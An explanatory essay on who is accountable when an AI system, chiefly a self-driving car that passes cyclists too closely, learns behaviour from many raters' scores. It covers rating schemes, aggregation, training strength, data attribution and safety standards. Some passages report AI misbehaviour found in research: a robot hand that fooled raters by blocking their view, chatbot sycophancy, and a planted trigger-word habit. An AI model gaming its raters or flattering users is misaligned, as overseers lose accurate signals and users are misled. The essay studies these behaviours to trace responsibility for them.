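# Who is accountable for a behaviour learned from many raters' judgments

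## How many people's ratings become one system's behaviour

Some AI systems behave as they do because many people scored or compared examples of their output, and a company then trained the systems towards whatever scored well. A self-driving car trained this way may pass cyclists too closely even though no rule in its specification or code tells it to, so an engineer has no rule to correct. The close pass is a learned behaviour, meaning a regularity in what a system does that came from training and not from a written rule. If the car injures a cyclist, several parties might have to answer for it: the people who gave the scores, the firm that recruited them, whoever wrote their instructions, and the developer, which is the company that trained the system and decided to release it.

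The question is easier to answer for older driving software, at least in principle. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this software has separate components for perceiving, predicting and planning, and relies on hand-written rules. An investigator can look for the rule that set the passing distance and the person who wrote it. In the newer designs the paper surveys, a single model learns to go from camera images to a path or a steering command, and even specialists can tell little about why it chooses one path over another.

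### From a rating to a released system

Training on ratings begins with candidate outputs. For example, given a recording of a road with a cyclist ahead, software generates several paths the car might take over the next few seconds, such as waiting behind the cyclist, swinging wide or passing through a narrow gap. Raters then judge the candidates. A rater is anyone whose scores or comparisons a developer uses to train or test a system, including paid labellers and customers who click a rating button. Paid raters normally follow a rating guideline, the written instructions on what to reward, what to penalise and by how much.

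Raters produce many separate judgments across many scenes, but training needs one signal. Aggregation combines the judgments into that signal by averaging scores, counting votes or fitting a statistical model to them. Often the developer also trains a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict the score raters would give to an output none of them has seen.

Once there is a signal, training can start. The system proposes new paths, software scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of path more likely. After many rounds, its behaviour becomes consistent, including the distance it usually keeps from bicycles. The developer then tests the system and decides whether to release it.

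The habits a system learns from ratings may differ from what the raters had in mind. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an experiment in which people rated a robot hand's attempts to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, so they could not tell whether the hand was reaching for the object or just blocking their view of it. The hand learned to block their view. Someone judging the gap between a car and a bicycle on a screen could make a similar mistake.

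### Waymo's ten-point scheme

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has published a rating scheme in enough detail to follow from start to finish. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 4,021 recorded driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and selected because something rare happens in it. One of its eleven categories is cyclists, which covers riders who lose control near the car and groups of riders. Raters scored paths in 1,984 of the scenes. Waymo released the ratings for 479 of these and kept the rest to test other people's models.

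Raters first watch the whole clip and mark the moment when the car has to make a decision. An existing prediction model generates up to 64 paths from that moment, software sorts them by type of manoeuvre, and the raters receive a shortlist of usually fewer than twelve. They pick three. At least one must show good driving, and the other two should show different and possibly worse choices.

Each of the three paths starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or for inefficiency, such as hesitation. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a path has several faults. Xu and colleagues count a path as safe and feasible if it scores at least 6. A path that comes too close to the cyclist and then brakes for no reason would lose 3 points and end at 7, unless the rater chose to deduct more. The published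 criteria list collisions, near-misses and "other unsafe conditions" under safety, but they give no clearance in metres, so each rater has to decide whether a path comes too close.

It is unclear how many raters looked at each scene. Xu and colleagues do not give a number or explain how they settled disagreements, if more than one person scored the same path. The dataset's home page, Waymo's *End-to-End Driving*, calls the raters "expert labelers" but does not give a number either. The page for the accompanying competition, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, mentions "a rater's score" for the paths, which is consistent with one rater per scene but does not establish it. The ratings for a given scene may therefore reflect only one person's judgment.

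The raters' tool also limits what they can judge. They can move through the recording and compare each candidate path with what the surrounding traffic did next, but the cyclist on the screen rides on exactly as recorded, however close a candidate path comes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes the same criticism of replayed recordings in general, in which other traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

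### The Rater Feedback Score

A driving model will hardly ever propose exactly one of the three rated paths, so Xu and colleagues devised the Rater Feedback Score, which marks a new path by its distance from the rated ones. They draw a zone of tolerance around each rated path and check whether the new path is inside it three and five seconds ahead. For a car travelling at 40 km/h or more, the zone extends 1 metre to either side at three seconds and 1.8 metres at five. At walking pace it is half as wide. A new path inside the zone gets the rater's score. Outside it, the score falls to a tenth of that value at double the tolerance, but any result below 4 is raised to 4.

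The width of that zone matters a good deal for the cyclist. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a path that clears the bicycle by a metre and a half. At 40 km/h, a model whose path runs 80 centimetres closer at the three-second mark can still earn the full 10, because the score depends on distance from the rated path and doesn't separately measure distance from the cyclist. Caution can also lower the score. In one published scene with a cyclist approaching from the left, a model's path was much slower than the one rated 10, and its score dropped.

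Waymo's two descriptions of the score also differ in one detail. Under the paper's rule, a new path gets the highest score that any of the three rated paths would give it, whereas Waymo's competition page scores it against the closest one. If a new path lay between a wide pass rated 10 and a tight pass rated 5, inside both zones but slightly nearer the tight one, it would earn 10 under the paper's rule and 5 under the competition page's. Anyone later trying to work out why a model came to favour tight passes would need to know which rule the training code used.

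There is some evidence that the score tracks good driving. *WOD-E2E* (2026), the version of the paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR, reports a test in a simulator where other road users do react. In 82% of cases, the path that raters had scored highest was also the best by the simulator's measures, such as collisions and leaving the road. Choosing paths by an older measure, the average distance from the path that the recorded car drove, found the best one in 51%. The raters' scores did clearly better, but in nearly one case in five their top path was not the best in the simulator. A model's leaderboard score is an average across the eleven categories, so its handling of cyclists counts for one eleventh of it.

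### Poutine, a model trained on the score

The score began as a way of testing models, and an outside team soon used it to train one. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Mila institute in Montreal, first taught a general model for images and text to drive by imitation, training it to predict the paths that real vehicles had taken in 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then trained it on the 479 scenes with public ratings. For each scene, the model proposed eight paths at a time, the Rater Feedback Score of each path served as its reward, and training shifted the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The team needed no reward model because the score can be calculated directly for any path.

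Poutine came first in Waymo's 2025 competition with a score of 7.986. The same model scored 7.91 without the ratings stage, so training on 1,437 rated paths, three for each scene, added less than a tenth of a point to the score from imitation alone. This matters for responsibility because a close pass by a system of this kind may well have come from the recorded driving it imitated, in which case training on the ratings only failed to remove it.

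Xu and colleagues more confidently credit Poutine's gain to the match between its reward and the final test. They point to another entry, AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward and scored 7.556. But the two models also learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward. In *NORD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later trained another model on the Rater Feedback Score, with about 450 rated examples, and it scored 7.709.

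A high score is weaker evidence of good driving when the same score is used to both train and evaluate the model. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that this kind of training may fit a model to the measure's thresholds, and that the ratings depend on the raters' instructions and on how the scene is framed. In the cyclist's case, a model that has reached the edge of the tolerance zone does not score higher by moving further from the bicycle.

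WOD-E2E is a research benchmark, so none of this is evidence of how Waymo trains its commercial cars. Waymo's dataset licence (2025) forbids outside users to operate a vehicle with the data or any model trained on it, so Rowe and colleagues may not use Poutine to drive a car. The licence does not cover what Waymo does with its own ratings. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the commercial system in simulation with rewards and penalties, with an AI system called the Critic assessing the driving. Waymo's 2026 post adds that feedback from riders and communities helps to identify driving that needs work, and that a separate onboard system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Neither post mentions the ten-point scheme.

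### Chatbots, and AI systems that do the rating

Chatbot developers adopted the procedure earlier. As Casper and colleagues described it in 2023, a rater sees two conversations and marks the better one, a reward model learns from many such pairs, and developers then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. Users can also rate answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually with no guideline. OpenAI used such clicks for its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. The chatbot's counterpart to the close pass is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues found that training on ratings can amplify sycophancy in some cases, though they thought it unclear how much of it such training causes.

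By 2026 AI systems do part of the rating, as Waymo's Critic does for its cars, but the balance between human and AI ratings for chatbots is not public. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its models of June 2026, includes a section on crowd workers, so people outside the company still have some role. Anthropic also lists synthetic data, which AI systems generate, as part of the models' training data. But *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. When an AI system does the rating, the search for a responsible person has to go back one step further, to whoever chose the instructions or examples it rates by.

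### Three forms of accountability

Accountability for the close pass can mean three different things. One is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm caused by its defective product, even without proof that anyone was careless. The injured cyclist would have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not whose mistake in training caused the defect.

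Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken, resulting in harm to someone who was owed that care. The cyclist would have to identify a careless act, such as issuing a vague rating guideline or skipping a test, and the person or company responsible for it.

Sign-off is the recorded decision by a named person or body that a system is safe enough to release. It happens before any accident and doesn't compensate anyone, but it shows who accepted the car's behaviour around cyclists and on what evidence.

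## Which decisions stand behind a learned behaviour

Negligence and sign-off both require a decision and someone who made it. People decided who would rate the car's driving, what instructions the raters would follow and how software would use their scores in training. Nobody at the developer decided that the car should pass cyclists closely, but changing any of these choices might have made it leave more room. An investigator can examine the decisions in the order they affect the system, asking what record would show each choice and who normally makes it. One party often involved is the labelling firm, which recruits raters and sells their ratings to developers.

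| Decision | Record that would show it | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who the raters are | Recruitment criteria, screening tests, contract with the labelling firm | The developer sets criteria and the labelling firm recruits |
| What the rating guideline rewards | Every dated version, plus replies to raters' questions | The developer's data or policy team |
| Which candidates raters see | The candidates shown, those left out, and the settings of the selection software | The developer's engineers |
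| How to combine the ratings | Each rater's separate answers and the code that merged them | The developer's engineers |
| How much the ratings count against other signals | The configuration file for the training run | The developer's engineers |
| How strongly to train towards the score | The same file, with results at other settings | The developer's engineers |
| What score is good enough | The test plan, with the date when someone fixed the threshold | The developer's safety or release team |

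Casper and colleagues list what companies should disclose about training on ratings, and their list covers part of this record. It includes how a company selected and trained its raters, chose the examples and checked raters' consistency, and whether it treated their disagreements as noise. It has no separate entry for the relative weights of the signals or the strength of training, although either can completely change the outcome.

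### The raters and the room their guideline leaves them

Early chatbot developers took different approaches to raters. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that variety would make up for lighter checking. A bias in OpenAI's ratings might therefore have come from its researchers, while Anthropic had chosen to leave part of the standard unwritten. A car developer that recruited only motorists to judge gaps between cars and bicycles would have made a similar choice, whether or not anyone there saw it as a choice.

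Raters have to use judgment even when they have a detailed guideline. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes how a rater compares two chatbot answers. The rater has to interpret the request, match it to principles that may be vague or in conflict, and decide which principle takes priority before picking an answer. Waymo's raters make a similar judgment when they decide whether a narrow gap counts as a near miss.

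Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion" and tried to measure it in two public sets of chatbot comparisons, one from Anthropic and the other PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair fitted each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs, so a rater had to rank them. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, raters still chose the other answer in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14 to 20% in the PKU set, depending on whether the question was about safety, helpfulness or overall preference.

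Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong. Neither dataset came with a complete list of its principles, so the raters were departing from principles the researchers added afterwards. The consensus among those principles also came from GPT-4o's reading of them, which is only one possible reading. That is why GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time when the team tested it as a rater. Still, the figures show that an investigator can't work out what raters rewarded by reading a list of principles, and needs the ratings themselves.

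The raters' priorities may also fail to reach the finished system. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each won a conflict, then compared rankings. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data ordered between 14 and 21% of principle pairs differently from the human raters. A version of the language model Llama 3 trained with one of those reward models differed from the raters on 71% of pairs, about the same as before the training. It would be hard to blame the raters for that model's priorities.

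In driving research, one person may fill several of the roles in the table. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 1,166 pairs of paths that the lead author labelled alone. The lead author also refined the guideline during the work, checked the labels against it afterwards and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. The team had GPT-5 label part of the much larger training set, using instructions distilled from the same guideline, and it agreed with the lead author on 82% of comparable test pairs. Someone tracing a behaviour back through such data would need the guideline's earlier versions and the discarded pairs as well as the final labels. The discarded pairs might include close passes that one reasonable person would accept and another would reject.

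Raters can score only the paths they are shown. According to Xu and colleagues, Waymo's selection software typically takes the leftmost, middle and rightmost paths from each group of similar manoeuvres. That gives raters a spread of passing distances, but if the model that generates the paths never produces a path that passes two metres from the bicycle, no rater can give that path a 10. Waymo also has raters write down why they chose a particular moment in the recording as the one that calls for a decision. These notes could show an investigator whether a rater had noticed the cyclist.

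### What two points for a near miss mean

The point values in a guideline can favour a close pass even if every rater applies them faithfully. Under Waymo's scheme, a path that narrowly misses a cyclist and has no other fault loses 2 points for safety and scores 8. A path that stays well clear but brakes needlessly and makes inefficient progress loses 1 point for each fault and also scores 8. Whoever set the values made one near miss count the same as a comfort fault plus an efficiency fault.

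The rule on extra deductions for multiple faults can then break the tie, because it applies to the cautious path but not to the near miss. If a rater uses it to deduct one point, the cautious path falls to 7 while the near miss stays at 8. Training a system on these scores would tend to favour the near miss, though no rater had called it good driving.

A path with one safety fault and one legality fault loses 4 points and scores 6, unless the rater deducts more. So a pass that is both dangerously close and illegal can reach Waymo's minimum for a safe and feasible path. Xu and colleagues also write that at least one path in every scene scores "higher than 6", which leaves some doubt about whether the threshold is at least 6 or more than 6. The difference matters to an investigator because this path meets the threshold only if a score of 6 is enough.

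Song and colleagues criticised the Rater Feedback Score for lacking a public rubric, which left the difference between a 7 and an 8 unclear. The point values that Xu and colleagues give address part of that criticism, but an 8 can still mean a near miss or a hesitant driver. A developer that keeps only totals could not later find out how many near misses its raters had scored at 8, so the record has to include each deduction.

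### Raters who disagree

Combining raters' judgments can produce a decision that most of the raters reject. Suppose a developer asks three people whether a car's pass is safe and whether it is lawful, and the car should make the pass only if it is both.

| | Safe? | Lawful? | Acceptable overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
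| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If software counts the votes on each question and combines the results, it accepts the pass. If it asks each rater for an overall verdict and counts those, it rejects the pass by two to one. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, because a court with several judges can reach opposite results depending on whether they vote on the issues or on the outcome. Better vote-counting cannot remove the problem in general. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that any rule that accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, and treats all people alike and all propositions alike, will sometimes fail to give a complete and consistent collective answer.

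Averaging points gives another result. On Waymo's scale, with no other faults, Rater A would give the pass 10 and the other two would each give it 8. The average is 8.67, well above 6, although two of the three raters think the pass is either unsafe or unlawful. The raters are not responsible for the developer's choice among these methods. An investigator needs each rater's answer to each question to see how much the method mattered.

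Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons, and the standard way to combine them is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring option A to option B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the comparisons as well as possible. If 60% of comparisons favour a tight pass and 40% a wide one, the tight pass's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.405.

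That number does not show why the comparisons split. Every rater may have been unsure, or 60% may have been motorists who always chose the tight pass and 40% cyclists who never did. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context: anything that affects the ratings but does not reach the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, since developers normally pool the data anonymously.

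Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If the tight pass is worth 1 point to each motorist, for the time saved, and −10 to each cyclist, its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4, and a rule based on averages would reject it. The Bradley-Terry model still gives the tight pass the higher reward because it won more comparisons. Casper and colleagues give a similar example and warn that treating disagreement as noise lets the majority win.

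With more than two options, the result can depend on which ones the developer included. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, this kind of training ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The developer might add a third option, waiting behind the bicycle. The motorists rank the tight pass first, the wide pass second and waiting last. The cyclists rank the wide pass first, waiting second and the tight pass last. The tight pass wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its average is 60%. The wide pass wins 40% against the tight pass and 100% against waiting, so its average is 70%. Adding waiting has therefore moved the wide pass into first place, even though no rater prefers waiting to both passes or has changed their opinion of either pass.

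Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the same rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the motorists pretended to prefer waiting to a wide pass, the wide pass would win only 40% of its comparisons and the tight pass would rank first again. This strategy would be very difficult to detect without a record of who made each comparison.

Developers have alternatives to the standard method. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) lists two other ways to combine preferences: expected utility, which accounts for their strength, and jury learning, in which the developer specifies whose judgments count and in what proportions. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each option, where a wide range can indicate hidden disagreement. Because these methods have been public for years, using the standard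 method is a choice, even for a developer that adopted it by default.

### How strongly to train

Once the reward model exists, an engineer has to decide how far training may move the system away from its earlier behaviour. A common approach is to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(new system ‖ starting system)

where KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new system's choices have moved from those of the starting system. The penalty λ (lambda) sets the price of moving. Buyl and colleagues print a plus sign before the KL term, but a penalty has to be subtracted from anything one is trying to maximise.

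If training fully achieves this goal, it multiplies the starting odds of a tight pass by e^(reward difference / λ). The 60/40 split gives a reward difference of 0.405, so the multiplier is 1.5 when the penalty λ is 1, about 2.8 when it is 0.4 and about 58 when it is 0.1. The table shows how often the trained car would choose the tight pass over the wide one if it had chosen the tight pass half the time before training, and if it had chosen it one time in ten.

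| Penalty (λ) | Tight passes, starting from 50% | Tight passes, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

At a penalty of 1, a car that started with no preference chooses each option in the same proportion as the raters did. At a penalty of 0.1, it almost always does what a modest majority of them preferred. The ratings are the same in every row, and an engineer sets the penalty. Casper and colleagues call the target behind this calculation "a particular design choice" and mention that others are possible.

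The right-hand column applies to cars like Poutine, which learned by imitation before any training on ratings. A car that has picked up a habit of wide passes from human drivers mostly keeps it under a high penalty and loses it under a low one. In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the percentages show where training is heading rather than what a given car will do. An engineer is also unlikely to choose the penalty with cyclists in mind, because that one setting affects everything the system learns from the ratings. The engineer clearly chose the penalty, but whether they could have foreseen its effect on passing distance depends on what the developer tested.

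### When human feedback overrode a written rule

For *The Ethical Decision Head*, published in August 2026, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues at Stony Brook University wrote down the behaviour they wanted from a system, then trained it partly on ratings that led it away from that behaviour. They constructed 200 scenarios in which a car could no longer avoid a crash by braking and had to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook, the team's written set of rules, identified the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction, and no real cars were involved.

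Two college students with no training in ethical theory supplied the human feedback by comparing pairs of outcomes and choosing the more ethically appropriate one. The team wanted their intuitions and did not ask them to apply the codebook. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from their choices and had a weight of 0.7 in the training signal, while fixed safety constraints had a weight of 0.3.

The trained system chose the codebook's action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although that was the correct answer in 100 of them. A program that always swerved left would have been right half the time. When the team replaced the human feedback with a reward calculated directly from each scenario, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

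The figures of 42.5% and 90.3% are not quite comparable. Each of the 40 test scenarios is worth 2.5 percentage points, so 90.3% cannot be a score on that test. It comes from a chart of accuracy during training, where the system with human feedback levelled off near 50%. Comparing 50% with 90% is fairer, and the difference is still large.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the system faithfully learned this. But the system may have learned noise instead. During training, the reward model's score levelled off while performance under the codebook kept falling, which they describe as overfitting to noise in the preferences. With only two raters, they also cannot tell a shared human preference from the quirks of two people, and they did not keep statistics on how consistently people had applied the codebook.

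For accountability, both explanations lead back to decisions that the team made and recorded in its paper. If the system learned the raters' views accurately, the result comes from the team's choice of raters and the question it put to them. The students answered the question they were asked. If the reward model overfitted, the result comes from the amount of data and the training settings. The weight of 0.7 contributed in either case, but the team reported no intermediate weights that would show how much.

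### Can anyone prove that particular ratings were the cause?

A record of decisions shows what might have caused the close pass. To find the actual cause, an investigator would ideally change one thing, retrain the system and see whether the behaviour went away. With ratings, that means removing the suspect ones before retraining. Data attribution takes less computing. It estimates which training examples contributed to a behaviour, but the estimates need checking against retrained models.

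Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause to test both approaches, using bonus rewards to train a small language model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". In an earlier run of nearly the same experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the habit's frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three attempts, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect. This is very clear causal evidence, although the model had also seen ten direct examples of the habit beforehand, and in one attempt it still produced the word about 65% of the time after the removal.

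The estimates that needed less computation did much worse. Many attribution methods compare the change that each training example makes to the model's internal numbers with the change that would produce the behaviour. Nautiyal found that ranking training steps only by the size of the change they made, ignoring the behaviour, did at least as well as the best of these methods in two of three attempts. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual responses, the results varied between attempts, and even between fresh samples from the same trained model.

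The behaviour varied too. Three training runs with identical settings produced models that gave the planted answer 100%, 40% and 70% of the time. If a developer retrained its car once without a suspect batch of ratings and the new car gave cyclists more room, the difference might be due to chance. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the training both with and without the batch. This is expensive for a large model, and the cost is an obstacle even in research. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) presents a way to check attribution methods with two to five times fewer retrained models, but demonstrates it on models far smaller than a modern chatbot.

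Attribution has also worked on a behaviour that nobody planted. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open language model that had begun to comply with dangerous requests when they came with harmless formatting instructions. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find the comparisons responsible. Retraining without the highest-ranked comparisons reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in them reduced it by 78%. These comparisons were evidently a major cause of the behaviour.

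Other behaviours have no such concentrated source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied probe-based attribution to sycophancy in a later OLMo model. Filtering out up to 60,000 comparisons had only a weak effect, although the same method worked on other behaviours. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports in *Predictive data debugging* that the whole dataset has about 260,000 comparisons, so the largest filter removed nearly a quarter of it. The sycophancy paper traces the behaviour to the "teacher" model behind the training answers, whose sycophancy passed to the new model even through comparisons on neutral subjects. In that case, no group of raters is to blame, and the relevant decision is the choice of candidate answers.

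The same could be true of the close pass. If a few hundred ratings from one badly briefed team had caused it, removing them should produce a wider pass, but if nearly every candidate path ran close to the bicycle, removing any one team's ratings would change little. Some evidence suggests that attribution can detect skewed ratings in the first case. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's data to simulate raters who favoured long or flattering answers. Their method, which estimates how much each example influences the reward model, found the altered labels better than the other methods they tried. Real raters' biases may be less tidy than the ones the researchers planted.

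All of this work requires the individual ratings. Ai2, which develops OLMo, says the tracing of its model's behaviour succeeded because the institute publishes each preferred and rejected response. An injured cyclist suing a company that keeps its ratings private would have nothing to analyse until the company handed them over.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Some philosophers doubt that tracing a learned behaviour back to people's decisions would lead to someone who deserves blame. Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. A machine that learns acquires behaviour that its makers did not choose and may be unable to predict. It would then be unfair to blame them, and pointless to blame the machine,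 so nobody is responsible.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say that any one of them is responsible for the result. The problem does not depend on machine learning, but training on ratings adds raters, a labelling firm and several engineering teams to the usual contributors. A rater who scored forty paths out of many thousands can truthfully say that the car would have behaved the same without their scores.

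One reply is that the developer's choices remain identifiable even when the behaviour was a surprise. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) supports this with an account of how the company's chatbots began, unintentionally, to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's release, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions. It then compared outputs from training and found that the reward for that personality tended to favour answers containing the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit had spread from the personality to conversations that didn't use it. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

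So OpenAI, with full access to its records, could trace an unplanned behaviour to a reward that its own staff had introduced. The evidence was mostly correlation, and OpenAI does not describe retraining the same model without the reward to confirm the link. But the evidence was specific enough for the company to know what to change.

A defender of Matthias could still object that finding a cause afterwards does not prove anyone could have foreseen it. OpenAI writes that it had rewarded the creature metaphors "unknowingly". It first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and found the source only after it had begun to train GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too. The objection is a good one when a truly strange behaviour first appears. It is weaker once users complain, because the developer then knows about the behaviour and decides whether to keep the system in service.

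The argument from unpredictability is also weak in the case of the car and the cyclist. A developer may not be able to predict the exact distance its car will learn to keep, but it knows that the car will meet bicycles and that training on ratings can produce habits nobody asked for. The gap Matthias described is real for behaviours that no reasonable test would have revealed, but a reasonable test would have revealed the close pass, because passing distance is easy to measure in a simulator or on a test track.

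Accountability is easier to assign than the number of contributors suggests, because they did not have equal control. The developer chose or approved the point values, the aggregation rule and the penalty, which raters did not choose and usually could not see. Even if no single employee understood how those settings would combine, the company could have found out before it put the car on the road.

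## Signing off a behaviour nobody specified

Sign-off is a developer's last chance to find the close pass before the car meets cyclists on public roads. For conventional software, an engineer's signature certifies only that the product meets a written requirement. A specification might require the car to leave at least 1.5 metres when it passes a bicycle. One engineer writes the rule, another tests it, and the person who signs can point to the requirement, the code and the test result. If 1.5 metres later proves too little, whoever chose the figure is responsible for the mistake.

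ISO 26262, the main international standard on failures of vehicle electronics and software, requires developers to trace each safety requirement back to a hazard and forward to the design and the tests. They list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and grade each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen and how easily people could avoid it. The grade determines how rigorous the development has to be. Each safety requirement must also be clear enough to verify.

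When a car learns from raters how much room to give cyclists, testers and reviewers can't check the distance in the usual way. No requirement states it, so a tester has nothing to compare the car's distance with, and no rule in the code sets it, so a reviewer has nothing to inspect. Nothing has malfunctioned either, because the cameras, the computer and the trained model all work as built. An engineer could honestly sign that training followed the company's procedure and that the average rating was high, and the car might still pass cyclists at 70 centimetres.

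Three newer documents deal with parts of this problem.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Harm from malfunctions in electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance falls short |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in vehicles, including the data they learn from |
| UL 4600 (first published 2020) | The safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision |

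A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. None of the four documents sets a minimum distance from a bicycle, and companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. But they describe most of what a developer needs to sign off the close pass responsibly: a requirement, a test that does not depend on the ratings, a threshold that can stop the release, a record of objections and a named person who accepts the remaining risk.

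### Writing the requirement after training

Under ISO 21448, the missing passing distance is an "insufficiency of specification", which the standard counts among the causes of harm, alongside poor performance. A developer that finds one has to add the missing requirement, even if training has already finished. For the cyclist, the new requirement might be that the car keeps at least 1.5 metres between its widest point and the rider throughout a pass, and waits behind when the road is too narrow. Testers can then measure the distance, and the car has a defined action when it cannot leave that much room.

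If a team writes a requirement of 1 metre after measuring that its car usually leaves cyclists 1.1 metres, the car will pass because the team chose a number it already met. The figure should therefore come from outside the training project, and traffic law is often the easiest source. German law requires drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. Britain's Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph. The sign-off record should include the figure's source, who chose it and whether that person had already seen the car's results.

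These figures also apply under EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a car to "maintain appropriate distances from other road users" but doesn't specify them in metres. It also requires the car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates, so a car in a German town has a legal minimum distance even if neither its specification nor its raters' guideline gives one.

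The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the 2022 rules, goes further for automated parking by requiring the manufacturer itself to specify the safety distance that a self-parking car keeps. One required test moves an object alongside the car, closer than the distance at which the car should react. A developer could run a similar test on an open road with a dummy cyclist, though the rules do not require it.

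A single distance will not cover every pass. Under ISO 21448, developers also look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a weakness becomes dangerous, such as low sun or a rider swerving round a pothole. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The close pass is an unknown hazard until someone measures it, and the developer then has to reduce the risk before release.

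To do that, the developer can rewrite the rating guideline and retrain, keep the car off narrow roads, or add a fixed rule that rejects any path closer to the cyclist than the minimum distance. The fixed rule has the advantage of restoring the older chain of accountability, in which an engineer writes the rule, a reviewer can read it and a tester can check it. It works only if the car detects the cyclist and estimates the distance correctly, so the developer still has to test the whole system.

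### Testing apart from the ratings

Raters who misjudge distance on a flat screen will probably misjudge it again if the developer asks them to test the finished car. A reward model trained on their scores will repeat the error. The developer therefore has to measure that distance in metres, in a simulator and on a track, without using anyone's rating.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most useful of the standards here. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO issues faster than a full standard.) It treats a dataset as having its own life cycle, from requirements through collection and labelling to checking and maintenance. Developers have to consider how faults in the data, including wrong labels, could lead to unsafe behaviour, and keep test data independent of training data.

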